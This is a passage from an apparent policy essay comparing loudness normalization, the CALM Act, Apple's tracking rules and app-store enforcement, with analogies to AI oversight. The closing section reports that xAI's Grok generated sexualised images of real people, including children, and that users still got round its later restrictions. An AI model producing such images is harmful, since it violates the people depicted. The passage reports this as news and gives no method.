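The ITU chose its formula by comparing meters with human judgment. At five sites around the world, people adjusted clips from television and radio until each one sounded as loud as a reference clip. Seven organisations submitted ten commercial meters, and a researcher added two simple measures as a baseline. One of the simple measures, a bass filter followed by an average of power, did best, with a correlation of 0.982 between its readings and the listeners' settings. Some meters with detailed models of hearing did about as well, within statistical error. The present formula extends the simple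 measure to several channels and takes little computation.

The formula still only estimates loudness, and the ITU doesn't consider it generally suitable for pure tones. Spotify's *Track not as loud as others?* tells artists that inaudible high frequencies can make the formula overestimate a song's loudness. Spotify would then play the song too quietly, so producers can't use this error to make their songs play louder. The ITU (2026) received a draft revision of the standard in August, so some details may change.

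### Turning songs up and down

Once a service has measured a song, it needs only one subtraction:

gain = target loudness − measured loudness

Spotify aims for −14 LUFS. It measures each song on arrival and applies the gain during playback, without altering the audio file. The first two rows of the table below show the earlier song after and before limiting, with its average levels now in LUFS. The third row shows Spotify's example of a quiet track.

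| Master | Measured loudness | Gain | Loudness at playback | Peak in the file | Peak at playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | −8 LUFS | −6 dB | −14 LUFS | −1 dB | −7 dB |
| Dynamic | −14 LUFS | 0 dB | −14 LUFS | −1 dB | −1 dB |
| Quiet | −20 LUFS | +4 dB | −16 LUFS | −5 dB | −1 dB |

The loud and dynamic masters play equally loud, but the loud one's peaks are now 6 dB lower. Its producer gave up some of the drums' force and gained no volume. Spotify says the dynamic version's peaks may even feel louder by contrast, and Apple says turning loud masters down can make them sound weaker. In terms of the earlier game, normalization removes *a*, the advantage of escalating, for listeners whose players use it, but the producer still bears *c*, their own loss.

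The quiet track needs a gain of 6 dB to reach −14, but that would lift its peaks above the ceiling, so Spotify stops at 4 dB to leave 1 dB of headroom. Any master whose peaks are more than 13 dB above its measured loudness will fall short of the target in this way. A producer of very dynamic music therefore still has a small reason to compress it. A lower target would weaken that reason, since a target of −18 with the same headroom would allow a gap of 17 dB.

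*Apple Switches to LUFS, Enables Sound Check by Default* (Shepherd, 2022) also lists YouTube, Tidal and Amazon at −14 LUFS, and Apple Music at −16. Other published lists give different figures for some of these services, and Apple's technical brief describes Sound Check, its normalization feature, without giving a figure. The exact number matters little to the race, because all the songs on a service have the same target.

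Normalizing every track separately would spoil some albums, because a soft ballad would play as loud as the rock song before it. So when someone plays an album in order, Spotify applies the same gain to every track. It adjusts tracks individually when the listener shuffles the album or plays songs from several albums. Apple's Sound Check can also work by album, and Apple gives Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* as an example of an album that depends on differences in volume between tracks.

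The Audio Engineering Society (AES), a professional body, recommends matching the loudest track on an album to the target and turning the others up or down by the same amount. According to its web page *Loudness Normalization*, studies favour keeping this adjustment even when a track plays outside the album. Measuring from the loudest track prevents a producer from making a single louder by surrounding it with quiet tracks, which would work if services used the album's average loudness.

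The idea owes much to the audio researcher Eelco Grimm, who worked with the streaming service Tidal to analyse the loudness of 4.2 million albums. Grimm Audio's *Recommendation for loudness normalization by music streaming services* reports that 80% of 38 listeners preferred album normalization with the loudest track at −14. Tidal adopted this method, but according to Grimm Audio's *AES td1008 ends the loudness war in music*, other services said they would do so only if it became an official AES standard. The AES first issued a recommendation and then, in July 2023, a full standard.

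Spotify's paying subscribers can choose a loudness target of −11 LUFS for noisy places or −19 LUFS for quiet ones. At −11, Spotify raises soft songs even if their peaks would exceed the ceiling, and uses a limiter to prevent distortion. The limiter removes some of the contrast from dynamic music.

Normalization also doesn't cover all playback. Spotify doesn't normalize in its web player or on other companies' devices, such as televisions and speakers. When Shepherd wrote in 2022, songs also played at their original loudness on Apple Music's website and in Tidal's browser player. Apple had turned Sound Check on by default only for new installations, so people who already had it off kept hearing loud masters as louder until they changed the setting or replaced the device. Producers can still make a record sound louder than others to listeners without normalization. Those listeners may include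 the people who decide how loud a record should be. Katz noted that many producers auditioned files in iTunes when Sound Check was off by default.

### Why loudness was easy to neutralize

A service can measure a song's loudness from the finished file, without visiting the studio or asking the producer. Anyone with the same file and formula can check the result.

Evening out loudness also leaves the music almost unchanged. Spotify's normal setting turns a whole song up or down by the same amount, so the balance between its sounds stays as the producer made it. Listeners who want the song louder can turn up the volume, so they lose nothing that a producer could offer to restore. Producers who like the sound of heavy compression can still use it.

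Services had their own reason to normalize loudness, because listeners disliked adjusting the volume between songs. Vickers, in *iTunes Sound Check*, expected the average consumer to welcome consistent loudness and noted that anyone who objected could turn the feature off. The ITU had cited audience annoyance as a reason for a common loudness measurement, and broadcasters had already adopted loudness targets after complaints about loud commercials. Spotify says it normalizes songs for "a more consistent listening experience", a reason that would apply even if every producer were happy with loud records.

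## What happened to music and television after the rules changed

Some of those who understood normalization best expected it to end the contest for loudness. Shepherd, a British mastering engineer, published a 2009 post called "How Spotify will end the Loudness Wars", and wrote in 2015 that YouTube had finally ended the war. Katz declared victory in October 2013, after Apple launched iTunes Radio, which used Sound Check on every song, and predicted that the war would be over by mid-2014. In 2021, Grimm Audio announced that the AES's new recommendation for streaming "ends the loudness war in music".

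When Shepherd looked back in 2024, very loud masters were still "business as usual", and he admitted to having been "more than a little over-optimistic". Even the new Beatles single measured −6 LUFS. It had been reasonable to expect quieter masters, because producers who dislike heavy limiting should stop using it if a louder master no longer plays louder.

### Loudness before and after normalization

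Țînț and Drăgulin (2025), in *From Data to Hits*, measured the loudness of the top 30 songs on Billboard's year-end US singles chart for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. The average rose from −12.5 LUFS in 1990 to −8.0 in 2010, then fell to −8.8 in 2020 as normalization spread. The average for all 120 songs, −9.7, implies about −9.5 for 2000, so hits became about 3 dB louder in the 1990s and 1.5 dB louder in the 2000s.

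Țînț and Drăgulin link the dip to normalization, but another of their measures suggests that engineers had barely changed how they made records. The peak-to-loudness ratio is the gap between a song's highest peak and its average loudness, and heavy limiting shrinks it. It fell from 12.6 dB in 1990 to 10.6 in 2000 and 9.3 in 2010, and it was still 9.3 in 2020. Adding the ratio to the loudness gives the average height of the peaks, which was 1.3 dB above full scale in 2010 and 0.5 dB above it in 2020. (A peak can exceed full scale because the smooth wave that a player reconstructs can rise above the samples.) The hits of 2020 were therefore quieter only because engineers had turned the music down, by less than a decibel on average, and they were limiting it as hard as before.

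More recent hits are about as loud. *Mastering trends in 2024* (Stewart, 2024) measured 54 songs that reached the top ten of Billboard's worldwide chart in the first half of that year. They averaged −8.3 LUFS, and most were within 1 dB of that. The loudest, Tate McRae's "greedy", measured −6. The quietest, a Taylor Swift song, measured −11.1, still louder than the average US hit of 1990. At its normal setting, Spotify would turn all of them down, by 5.7 dB on average. Stewart saw a possible sign that normalization was starting to let engineers choose whatever level suited the music, but few of these songs were much quieter than the average.

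| Songs | Year | Average loudness (LUFS) | Peak-to-loudness ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 US hits (Țînț and Drăgulin) | 1990 | −12.5 | 12.6 |
| Top 30 US hits (Țînț and Drăgulin) | 2000 | about −9.5 (implied) | 10.6 |
| Top 30 US hits (Țînț and Drăgulin) | 2010 | −8.0 | 9.3 |
| Top 30 US hits (Țînț and Drăgulin) | 2020 | −8.8 | 9.3 |
| 54 global top-ten songs (Stewart) | 2024 | −8.3 | not given |

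The rise from −8.8 to −8.3 doesn't show that the race resumed after 2020, because the samples differ. The US chart ranks songs by their popularity over a whole year, while Stewart included any recent song that spent a week in the global top ten. The figure for 1990 is also uncertain. Țînț and Drăgulin bought all their files from Apple Music, which may sell later remasters of old songs. Their loudest track, at −4.2 LUFS, came from the 1990 chart, which is odd because that year averaged −12.5. If some of those files are remasters, the original records were probably quieter and the true rise since 1990 was larger.

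Amateurs seem to master more quietly than professionals. In *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters*, Mourgela, Quinton and colleagues (2024) analysed 150,217 masters uploaded to MixCheck Studio, a website that checks recordings for technical faults. About 79% were louder than −14 LUFS, Spotify's target, and nearly 92% were louder than −16, the figure they give for Apple Music. But the masters clustered near −14, well below the hits. People who upload a song to be checked may care more than most about meeting a target, and the data cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether amateurs have become quieter.

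The timing also complicates the case for normalization. Many studies found that the dynamic range of popular music reached its lowest point in 2004 and then recovered a little. *Dynamics and Low-Frequency Ratio in Popular Music Recordings since 1965* (Oehler, Reuter and Czedik-Eysenberg, 2015) found this recovery in Germany's year-end charts too, but only until 2010. From 2011 to 2013, German hits became significantly louder and less dynamic again. The recovery began four years before Spotify launched, so streaming can't have started it. But the reversal after 2010 suggests that engineers still had room to make hits louder, so normalization may deserve some credit for the later plateau.

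The largest sample is of little help on this point. Grimm's *Analyzing Loudness Aspects of 4.2 Million Musical Albums* (2019) found evidence of the loudness war's development in Tidal's catalogue. But Grimm did the research in 2017, less than a year after Tidal added normalization to its apps (MeterPlugs, *Tidal Adds Loudness Normalization*, October 2016), so nearly all of those albums must have been released before normalization.

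On this evidence, loudness stopped rising but stayed close to its peak. Normalization probably helped stop the rise, but the rise had already slowed by half in the 2000s, and nobody knows how loud today's hits would be without normalization. A similar result in AI would be worth having but incomplete. If developers had already cut their safety testing to a minimum, an equally successful intermediary would prevent further cuts but would not restore the lost testing.

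### Why masters stayed loud

Normalization turns down loud masters for most listeners, but most of the people who make those masters switch it off. In the interview *Ian Shepherd On Loudness & Dynamics* (Houghton, 2023), Shepherd estimated that 80% to 90% of people who listen online or on devices hear normalized music. His estimate depends mainly on YouTube, where he reckoned about four times as many people listen to music as on all other streaming services combined. He also estimated that half of the listeners on those other services have normalization on by default. When he surveyed engineers and musicians on social media, 75% said they turned it off because they wanted to hear the music exactly as it was mastered. In 2024, he wrote that only 17% of ordinary listeners do the same.

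An engineer who has turned normalization off hears each new master next to hits that play at full level, so a quieter master sounds weak. Engineers therefore act as if normalization covered much less listening than it does. Shepherd called it a "cruel irony" that the people who care most about audio hear it in a way that almost nobody else does.

These figures are rough. Shepherd estimated the audience share himself from the user numbers he could find, and his respondents were whoever chose to answer in a Facebook group. The true share of engineers who switch normalization off could be well below 75%, but even half of them would be enough to keep the old habit going.

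Pressure for loudness also starts before mastering. Shepherd told Houghton that many mixes are already extremely loud when they arrive, and that clients rarely approve a master quieter than the mix they sent. Turning such a mix down achieves little because limiting has already damaged the sound. The loudest album he had mastered measured −7 LUFS for this reason. Record companies and artists who believe that loudness is essential to their success also still press hard for it.

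Some music is still played without normalization. In 2023, SoundCloud, Bandcamp and Beatport (a download shop popular with DJs) did not normalize, and CDs play at their original level unless the listener changes the volume. Shepherd estimated that about one in five listeners hear loud masters at full volume. As the coverage threshold implies, whether that share justifies a loud master depends on what the producer loses by making one. A producer who can add a few decibels without hearing any harm loses nothing by doing so. Shepherd doubts that this is often possible, because past a certain point the extra limiting makes music tiring to hear.

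Many producers of electronic music, metal and hip-hop also like the dense sound of heavy limiting, and even Shepherd enjoys Skrillex's "Bangarang", at about −5 LUFS. He argues that they could get the same sound at a much lower level by limiting the music just as hard and turning down the limiter's output. This is true, but the loud and quiet files would sound alike on a normalized service, so a producer who wants the density has no reason to turn the output down. Some of the loudness in the charts may therefore be a harmless by-product of a sound the artist chose.

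The lack of a link between loudness and sales probably matters most. Vickers found no relationship between a record's dynamic range and how well it sold. In an informal check, Shepherd listened to an hour of a UK Top 50 playlist on SoundCloud without normalization. The number one song was 6 or 8 dB louder than the number two, and similar differences ran through the rest of the list with no apparent effect on popularity.

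If loudness never sold records, normalization could change producers' behaviour only by changing their beliefs. A company that releases a loud record sees no fall in sales, so it has no reason to conclude that the loudness was pointless. Shepherd said that the technology was basically "a done deal" by 2023, and that artists and engineers still had to be won over.

He has had more success with a demonstration than with arguments. His website Loudness Penalty lets engineers hear a master at the level a streaming service would use, and he says they understand when they compare a −4 LUFS version with a −10 LUFS version, both played at −14 LUFS. He developed the site with MeterPlugs, a company that also sells his audio software, so he has some commercial interest in this conclusion. But it fits the diagnosis, since engineers who switch normalization off don't hear how their masters sound when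 it is on.

### Dolby's loudness limit

Dolby Atmos, a format for immersive sound, has a loudness limit that engineers can't switch off. An Atmos file stores sounds as separate objects, and the listener's equipment arranges them for whatever speakers or earbuds are in use. This processing needs plenty of room below the maximum signal level. According to Shepherd, Dolby sets a maximum loudness of −18 LUFS, and several British mastering engineers told him that a mix 0.1 dB over the limit would be rejected.

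The same songs therefore exist in two versions of very different loudness. Shepherd says, for example, that the two albums Taylor Swift made during the pandemic lockdowns came out at about −7 LUFS in stereo and −18 in Atmos. He prefers the Atmos versions even on earbuds, and engineers have told him they like working in Atmos because they don't have to worry about loudness.

The rule doesn't require dynamic music. An engineer could satisfy it by turning a heavily limited stereo mix down by 11 dB. But nobody would gain by doing so, since rival mixes must follow the same rule, and it would leave most of the available headroom unused.

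In principle, a streaming service's normalization also removes the advantage of a louder mix. But the service turns a song down only after delivery, so engineers can keep judging their work at a level that listeners will never hear. Atmos's limit applies before delivery, so they have to judge the mix at the permitted level from the start. The limit is an admission rule that covers every Atmos mix, and no one can doubt that it applies to everyone else.

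Shepherd used to say that a binding standard for music was impossible because artists would demand their freedom or rebel. He later said that Atmos has one and "people are getting on with it". They may have accepted it easily because they gave up so little. The format was new, with no back catalogue of loud mixes to match, and anyone who wanted a loud version could still release one in stereo. Shepherd also worried in 2023 that the loudness war would eventually reach Atmos. His account relies on what a handful of engineers told him.

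### Loud commercials on television

Television had a different loudness problem, because advertisers wanted their commercials to stand out from the programmes around them. European broadcasters dealt with it through R 128, a recommendation published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in 2010, which sets a target of −23 LUFS for both programmes and commercials. The EBU can't compel its members to follow it, though its *Loudness in Streaming* (2020) describes the recommendation's adoption as successful.

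The US television industry's standards body, the Advanced Television Systems Committee (ATSC), already had a recommended practice, A/85, with a usual target of −24. In December 2010 Congress passed the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act, which required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, to make A/85 binding for commercials. The FCC had received more than 130,000 complaints in 2010, the vast majority about loud commercials, according to *Streaming services* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

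Congress placed the duty to comply on intermediaries (television stations and cable and satellite operators) rather than on advertisers. Under the FCC's rules, which took effect in December 2012, the average loudness of a commercial must not exceed that of the surrounding programme.

A station can't easily measure every commercial, so the rules contain safe harbours, conditions under which the FCC assumes that a station or operator has complied. To qualify for the commercials it inserts, a station or operator must routinely use suitable loudness equipment and keep records of maintenance and testing. For commercials in programming supplied by others, it can rely on the supplier's certificate that they meet the standard, as long as it makes spot checks when appropriate. An intermediary can satisfy the law mostly by having the right process and paperwork.

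Enforcement begins with viewer complaints. If the FCC sees a pattern or trend in them, it notifies the station or operator, which then has 30 days to check 24 hours of programming on the channel concerned. The FCC has never said how many complaints make a pattern. The station or operator does the check itself, knowing that the FCC is watching.

The threat behind this procedure has been weak. *Are TV Commercials Too Loud*, an article by the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports that then-FCC chairman Ajit Pai told the act's author, Representative Anna Eshoo, that the agency received thousands of complaints a year about commercial volume but had never brought an enforcement action under the act. He apparently wrote this in 2020, nearly eight years after the rules took effect.

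Even so, complaints fell substantially in the first few years, according to the FCC's *Updates to the Commission's Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2025), and the FCC took this as a sign of real effort by the industry. Complaints about broadcast, cable and satellite television numbered about 750 in 2022 and 825 in 2023, then rose to at least 1,700 in 2024. These totals are so far below the 130,000 for 2010 that the counts may not measure the same thing. They are also hard to reconcile with the thousands a year that Pai mentioned.

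Complaint counts are a poor substitute for measuring how loud commercials are. They can fall because viewers give up on complaining or move to streaming, and they can rise because a news story reminds people that they can complain. Communications Daily's *Industry Groups Say FCC Can't Tighten CALM Act Rules* (2025) reports that the National Association of Broadcasters, a trade group, asked the FCC for records that would show how many complaints concerned broadcast stations. The group also wanted the complaint form to collect more specific information. The early fall in complaints suggests that many stations complied without any penalty, perhaps because they had bought the equipment and had little reason not to use it, but we can't tell from the counts how well the rule works now.

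### How advertisers get around an average

Some commercials may annoy viewers while obeying the rule. The FCC mentions in its notice anecdotal reports of advertisers who open with exceptionally loud sounds and then lower the volume to keep the average within the limit.

Suppose a programme averages −24 LUFS. A 30-second commercial spends its first five seconds at −18 and the remaining 25 at −28. Because the meter averages power, the loud opening accounts for about two-thirds of the total, and the commercial averages −24. It complies with the rule even though it begins 6 dB louder than the programme's average.

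The Hearing Loss Association of America told the FCC that such openings were jarring, particularly for people who had turned up the volume to follow the dialogue. A better measure could detect them. The EBU's supplement to R 128 for short items such as commercials also limits the loudness of any three-second stretch to 5 dB above the target, and the opening in the example would exceed that limit.

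The FCC asked in its notice whether the US standard should use something other than a simple average. But the CALM Act requires the agency to follow A/85 and its successors, so a new measure would probably have to come from the ATSC, the industry's committee. An AI benchmark that averages a model's behaviour over thousands of answers has the same weakness, because a few dangerous answers barely change the score.

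### Commercials on streaming services

The CALM Act doesn't cover streaming, which draws a growing share of complaints. Eshoo and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced bills in 2023 to extend it, but both died in committee. In its 2025 notice, the FCC asked whether it had the authority to act on streaming without Congress, and promised to seek public comment on a further notice before adopting any rule for streaming providers. The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted a new rule since, and in July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the agency's enforcement as limited.

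Intermediaries that set loudness targets can also end up competing with one another. The EBU notes that streaming services typically play audio at a higher level than broadcasting standards allow. A broadcaster that streams at −23 LUFS sounds 9 dB quieter than a service at −14, which gives it a reason to raise its level. The large music services seem to have avoided this competition by settling on similar targets.

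California has filled part of the legal gap with SB 576, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and bars video streaming services from playing commercials louder than the programmes they interrupt. In a statement from the California Governor's Office (2025), the bill's sponsor, State Senator Thomas Umberg, said the idea came from parents whose sleeping baby could be woken by a loud streaming ad. The Motion Picture Association and the Streaming Innovation Alliance opposed the bill, arguing that many services were already working on the problem, according to Fox Business' *California cracks down on loud streaming ads under new state law* (2026).

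The law requires services to act consistently with the FCC's regulations, so it is no stricter than the federal rule and presumably has the same weakness of relying on average loudness. The California Legislature's *Video streaming services* (2025) explains that viewers can't sue under the law, and the Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2025) points out that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

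It also left out YouTube, TikTok and other sites where users post their own videos, along with music and podcast services. A second law, SB 96, closes these gaps. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026. The amended bill, the California Legislature's *Streaming services* (2026), sets a starting date of 1 January 2027. No organisation had registered opposition by the committee's July hearing, whereas SB 576 had met resistance.

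SB 96 will apply to companies that had already evened out the loudness of songs without a law requiring it. Umberg says people who stream music or podcasts still routinely hear sudden jumps in volume when a commercial begins. If he is right, the reason may be that advertisers pay streaming services for listeners' attention, so a service that turns down their commercials risks displeasing them. The service loses nothing by turning down a loud song, because record producers don't pay it to make one song stand out from the next.

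## App stores, from limits on tracking to rules for AI apps

Apple has far more power over app makers than a streaming service has over record producers. It can reject an app before release or remove it afterwards. Because it also makes the iPhone's operating system, it can decide what data an installed app can read. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* say that experts review every app, and that developers who try to trick the reviewers will lose both the app and their membership of the developer programme. Google has similar powers over Android phones through its store, Google Play.

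App review involves much more judgment than measuring loudness. Apple uses a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it", to explain in its guidelines which content is "over the line". An app developer often has to submit an app to find out whether Apple will accept it, whereas a record producer can work out exactly how far Spotify will turn a song down.

### How Apple restricted tracking

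Many free apps make their money from advertising, and advertisers pay more to reach people whose habits they know. An app that collected more data could therefore earn more than its rivals. This was only partly a race to the bottom, because it mainly hurt users rather than the competing developers. In terms of the earlier game, a developer lost little by escalating, so an intermediary would need nearly complete coverage to stop the escalation.

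The iPhone had made this kind of data collection easy. Its operating system gave apps the Identifier for Advertisers, a random number unique to each phone. If a running app and a shopping app both sent that number to a data broker, the broker could tell that the same person used both. People who objected had to find a setting that switched the identifier off.

App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which Apple began enforcing in April 2021, ended tracking by default by requiring an app to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the person refuses, the operating system gives the app a row of zeros in place of the advertising identifier. Apple also forbids developers from identifying the phone by other means, but the operating system can't enforce this rule automatically.

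Most people refused to be tracked. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) cites early refusal rates of between 60% and 95%. It also cites the Financial Times, which estimated that ATT would cost leading technology companies about $10 billion but later reported that companies had found the effect smaller than they feared. *The PET Paradox* (2024), which reviews later research, says that ATT seriously hurt Meta's revenue but had only a small effect on how developers made money, moving some of them from advertising towards paid apps and in-app payments.

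Apple's rule covered nearly every iPhone, but some marketing companies avoided it by moving their budgets to Android, where tracking was still easy. Android has a setting for its own advertising identifier, but *From Ad Identifiers to Global Privacy Control* (Zimmeck, 2024) found that it had no substantial effect on how 1,811 popular free apps sold and shared data.

### What changed inside the apps

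Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of the same apps from before and after the change. They started with 12,000 iPhone apps from the UK store. In October 2021, they re-downloaded the apps that developers had updated to comply with Apple's new rules. This gave them 1,759 pairs, of which 1,685 worked in their tests.

The researchers searched each app's code for known tracking libraries, ready-made components that collect user data, usually for an advertising or analytics company. They also ran each app for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded what it sent. They ran the old versions on a phone that allowed tracking and the new versions on one that refused it.

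| What Kollnig and colleagues measured | Before ATT | After ATT |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Average number of tracking libraries | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted at first launch | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the operating system's version | 79.9% | 86.9% |
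| Apps that sent the phone's name | 2.5% | 4.2% |

The fall to zero shows what happens when a user refuses. Apps can still read the identifier of anyone who agrees, but many developers didn't ask. About half of the updated apps contained the code needed to read the identifier, and only a quarter declared that they might request permission. Some of the others may never have used the identifier, but developers clearly gave up a good deal of access without checking whether users would grant it.

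The figures for tracking libraries probably make ATT look less effective than it was. The most common library counted is Apple's own system for telling advertisers which adverts worked, which Apple designed to be more private. Other libraries also report crashes or count visits. The increase in domains contacted is also partly an artefact of Google reorganising its analytics services. More than half of the increase comes from a single Google address, which 4.1% of apps contacted before and 47.4% afterwards.

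The rise in the device information that apps send is more worrying. A company that knows a phone's model, language, network and software version can sometimes recognise the phone without any official identifier, a technique called fingerprinting. Developers also need some of these details to fix faults, so sending them doesn't prove that anyone uses them for fingerprinting. But Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps that sent device details to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Umeng's server returned an identifier that the apps could share, which was a clear substitute for the official one.

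Kollnig and colleagues reported this to Apple in November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. When they checked again in February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier. Others were exchanging similarly sized messages with a new Umeng address, but extra encryption kept the researchers from reading them. About ten apps tested on a newer version of the operating system didn't show the same behaviour, so Apple may have fixed the problem there.

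ATT therefore worked completely where the operating system could withhold information, and much less well where Apple had to catch developers breaking a rule. Large companies also had legal substitutes for the identifier. Google and Facebook can recognise people who sign in to different apps with the same account, whereas a small data broker without such accounts depended far more on the identifier. Kollnig and colleagues concluded that Apple had increased privacy but, in doing so, had concentrated data in fewer companies.

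Apple is in a weaker position with AI apps because it mostly has to catch violations. A chatbot app usually just gives users access to a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change the model at any time without sending Apple a new version of the app.

### Labels that developers write themselves

Apple introduced privacy labels alongside ATT to tell people, before they install an app, what data it collects. Developers fill in the labels themselves. Of the updated apps that Kollnig and colleagues studied, 22.2% were labelled as collecting no data. Four-fifths of those contained at least one tracking library, and 68.6% contacted a known tracking domain as soon as they started.

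Only three of the apps with a "no data" label were in the store's charts, so false labels of this kind mostly affected apps that few people used. More popular apps could still omit some of the data they collected from their labels. Tracking libraries commonly create an identifier for each user, but only 53.2% of apps with Facebook's library and 42.2% of those with Google's main analytics library disclosed that they collected one.

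Many of these developers probably made honest mistakes, because they often don't know what data another company's library collects. Kollnig and colleagues suggested that Apple could catch more errors by scanning apps' code automatically, as they had done. A store would find it harder to check AI developers' descriptions of their own safety testing, because an app's code contains no record of the tests.

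### One rule for Apple and another for its rivals

Apple sells advertising in its own store, so ATT restricted companies that compete with it. Apple defines tracking as combining one company's data with another's, or passing data to a data broker, so it can combine data from its own services without showing the ATT prompt. Kollnig and colleagues found that the App Store collected the phone's serial number, which the owner can't change, and another permanent identifier that Apple had denied to other developers since 2013.

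Apple's share of the advertising market tripled after ATT, according to *The PET Paradox*, which relays three possible reasons: Apple exempted its own data, worded its own consent request more invitingly than the one it imposed on others, and gave its advertisers faster and more detailed results than other advertising networks could.

Apple replies that its data are first-party, meaning they come from people's dealings with Apple itself. When one of the researchers asked Apple about data from its advertising system, the company did not deny that it might use them for advertising, but said it aimed adverts only at groups of at least 5,000 people with similar interests. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that Apple singles people out, but not to the complaint about competition, because an advertising network that targeted only large groups would still have to show the ATT prompt.

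European regulators have mostly sided with the complainants. France and Italy fined Apple over ATT in 2025. In August 2026, Germany's competition authority found that Apple gave its own apps more favourable consent prompts than it gave other developers' apps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026) collects commentary on the settlement, including one writer's observation that "Ask App Not to Track" was the top button in the prompt for other companies' apps, while the option to refuse personalised adverts was at the bottom of Apple's own prompt.

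Apple agreed to remove discouraging symbols and wording, including the word "track", from the prompt in Germany. Developers will have more room to explain why they want the data, and can combine Apple's request with the one that data protection law requires. These changes make competition fairer but will probably also lead more people to accept tracking. Apple could instead have addressed the charge of unequal treatment by using the original prompt for its own advertising too.

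In September 2026, a former UK antitrust director brought a $2.7 billion class action against Apple, claiming that the company launched App Tracking Transparency (ATT) to put developers at a disadvantage and benefit itself, according to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026). *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) reports that, in tests, the App Store app stored adverts on a phone without asking the user or offering a way to opt out, though the app would work without them.

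ATT does deny apps the identifier when users refuse tracking, so none of this means it was only a pretext. But any company that sets the rules for a market it also competes in will face the same suspicion, and Apple and Google both now offer their own AI assistants.

### From personal data to fake nudes

In November 2025, Apple extended its consent requirements to AI. Rule 5.1.2(i) requires an app to clearly disclose when it will share personal data with third-party AI and to get explicit permission first, according to Particle.news' *Apple Tightens App Store Rules on Copycats and AI Data Sharing*. This gives people some control over where their data go, but doesn't require the AI that receives the data to be safe. The rule also seems to have the same gap as ATT. It applies to sharing with third parties, so a company that runs its own model may not need to ask. And if a developer sends data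 to another company's AI from its own servers, Apple can't see the transfer.

The stores' rules on sexual images address harm more directly. Apple bans pornographic apps, and Google Play bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Both stores still carried "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could easily make such images, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026).

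Three months later, the same group, Campaign for Accountability, investigated how people find these apps. Its second *TTP Report* (2026) describes how the stores' search boxes suggested more terms for finding them. Apple also sold the adverts at the top of three of the searches, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Android Authority (2026) reports April totals of 18 apps on Apple's store and 20 on Google's, with 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue between them. Some had age ratings that let children download them. The two investigations covered different questions, so the lower number of apps in April doesn't show that the stores had improved since January.

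The removals mostly followed complaints from outside:

| 2026 | What prompted action | What Apple did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Reporters asked about apps that researchers had named | Removed 15 apps |
| July | San Francisco sent a cease-and-desist letter naming eight apps | Removed several apps |
| November | An investigation uncovered a network of disguised apps | Removed 19 apps |

The April count comes from Particle.news' *Apple and Google Pulled Apps After Report Found Stores Steering Users*. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that San Francisco also told Google to remove five apps. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) describes Apple's response in July.

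The apps in the November case hid deepfake tools behind ordinary features to get through review, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Apple had tightened its rules against this weeks earlier. It said, on a page of developer news headed by *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, that apps must actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. A new rule, 2.5.19, restated an existing ban on "bait-and-switch" apps, which show reviewers one thing and do another after approval. Developers who break it can lose their membership as well as the app.

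Apple says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems last year. App review may well catch most such apps, since outsiders see only those that get through. But the stores' incentives are mixed. If they took a commission of 15% to 30% on the $122 million, they earned roughly $18 million to $37 million from apps that their own rules prohibit. That is trivial for companies of this size, so it seems more likely that the stores carried these apps because of weak checking than because they wanted the money.

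*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a later, much larger estimate by the Tech Transparency Project that the two companies made $3.9 billion from such apps. Sherman campaigns for action against the stores, and the estimate includes Grok, a general chatbot that many people pay for without ever making a sexual image.

### The pressure to remove X and Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is also available within his social network, X. Around the start of 2026, X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs, including children. It generated millions of sexualised images, according to the OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026). In January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem.

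Neither company did, and Apple said little in public. But it later told senators in a letter that it had privately pressured the developers. NBC News obtained the letter, which 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* summarises. Apple found that X and Grok both broke its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected a first update to Grok because the changes didn't go far enough. It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove Grok from the store. It approved Grok only after further changes.

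Over the same period, xAI limited who could use Grok's image tools and restricted edits to photographs of real people. Apple's threat probably contributed, but xAI also faced a public scandal, and outsiders can't tell which pressure mattered more. The changes helped, and NBC News reported in April that far fewer such images were appearing than in January. But it had still documented dozens of new cases in a month, as some users found ways to put women in more revealing clothes.

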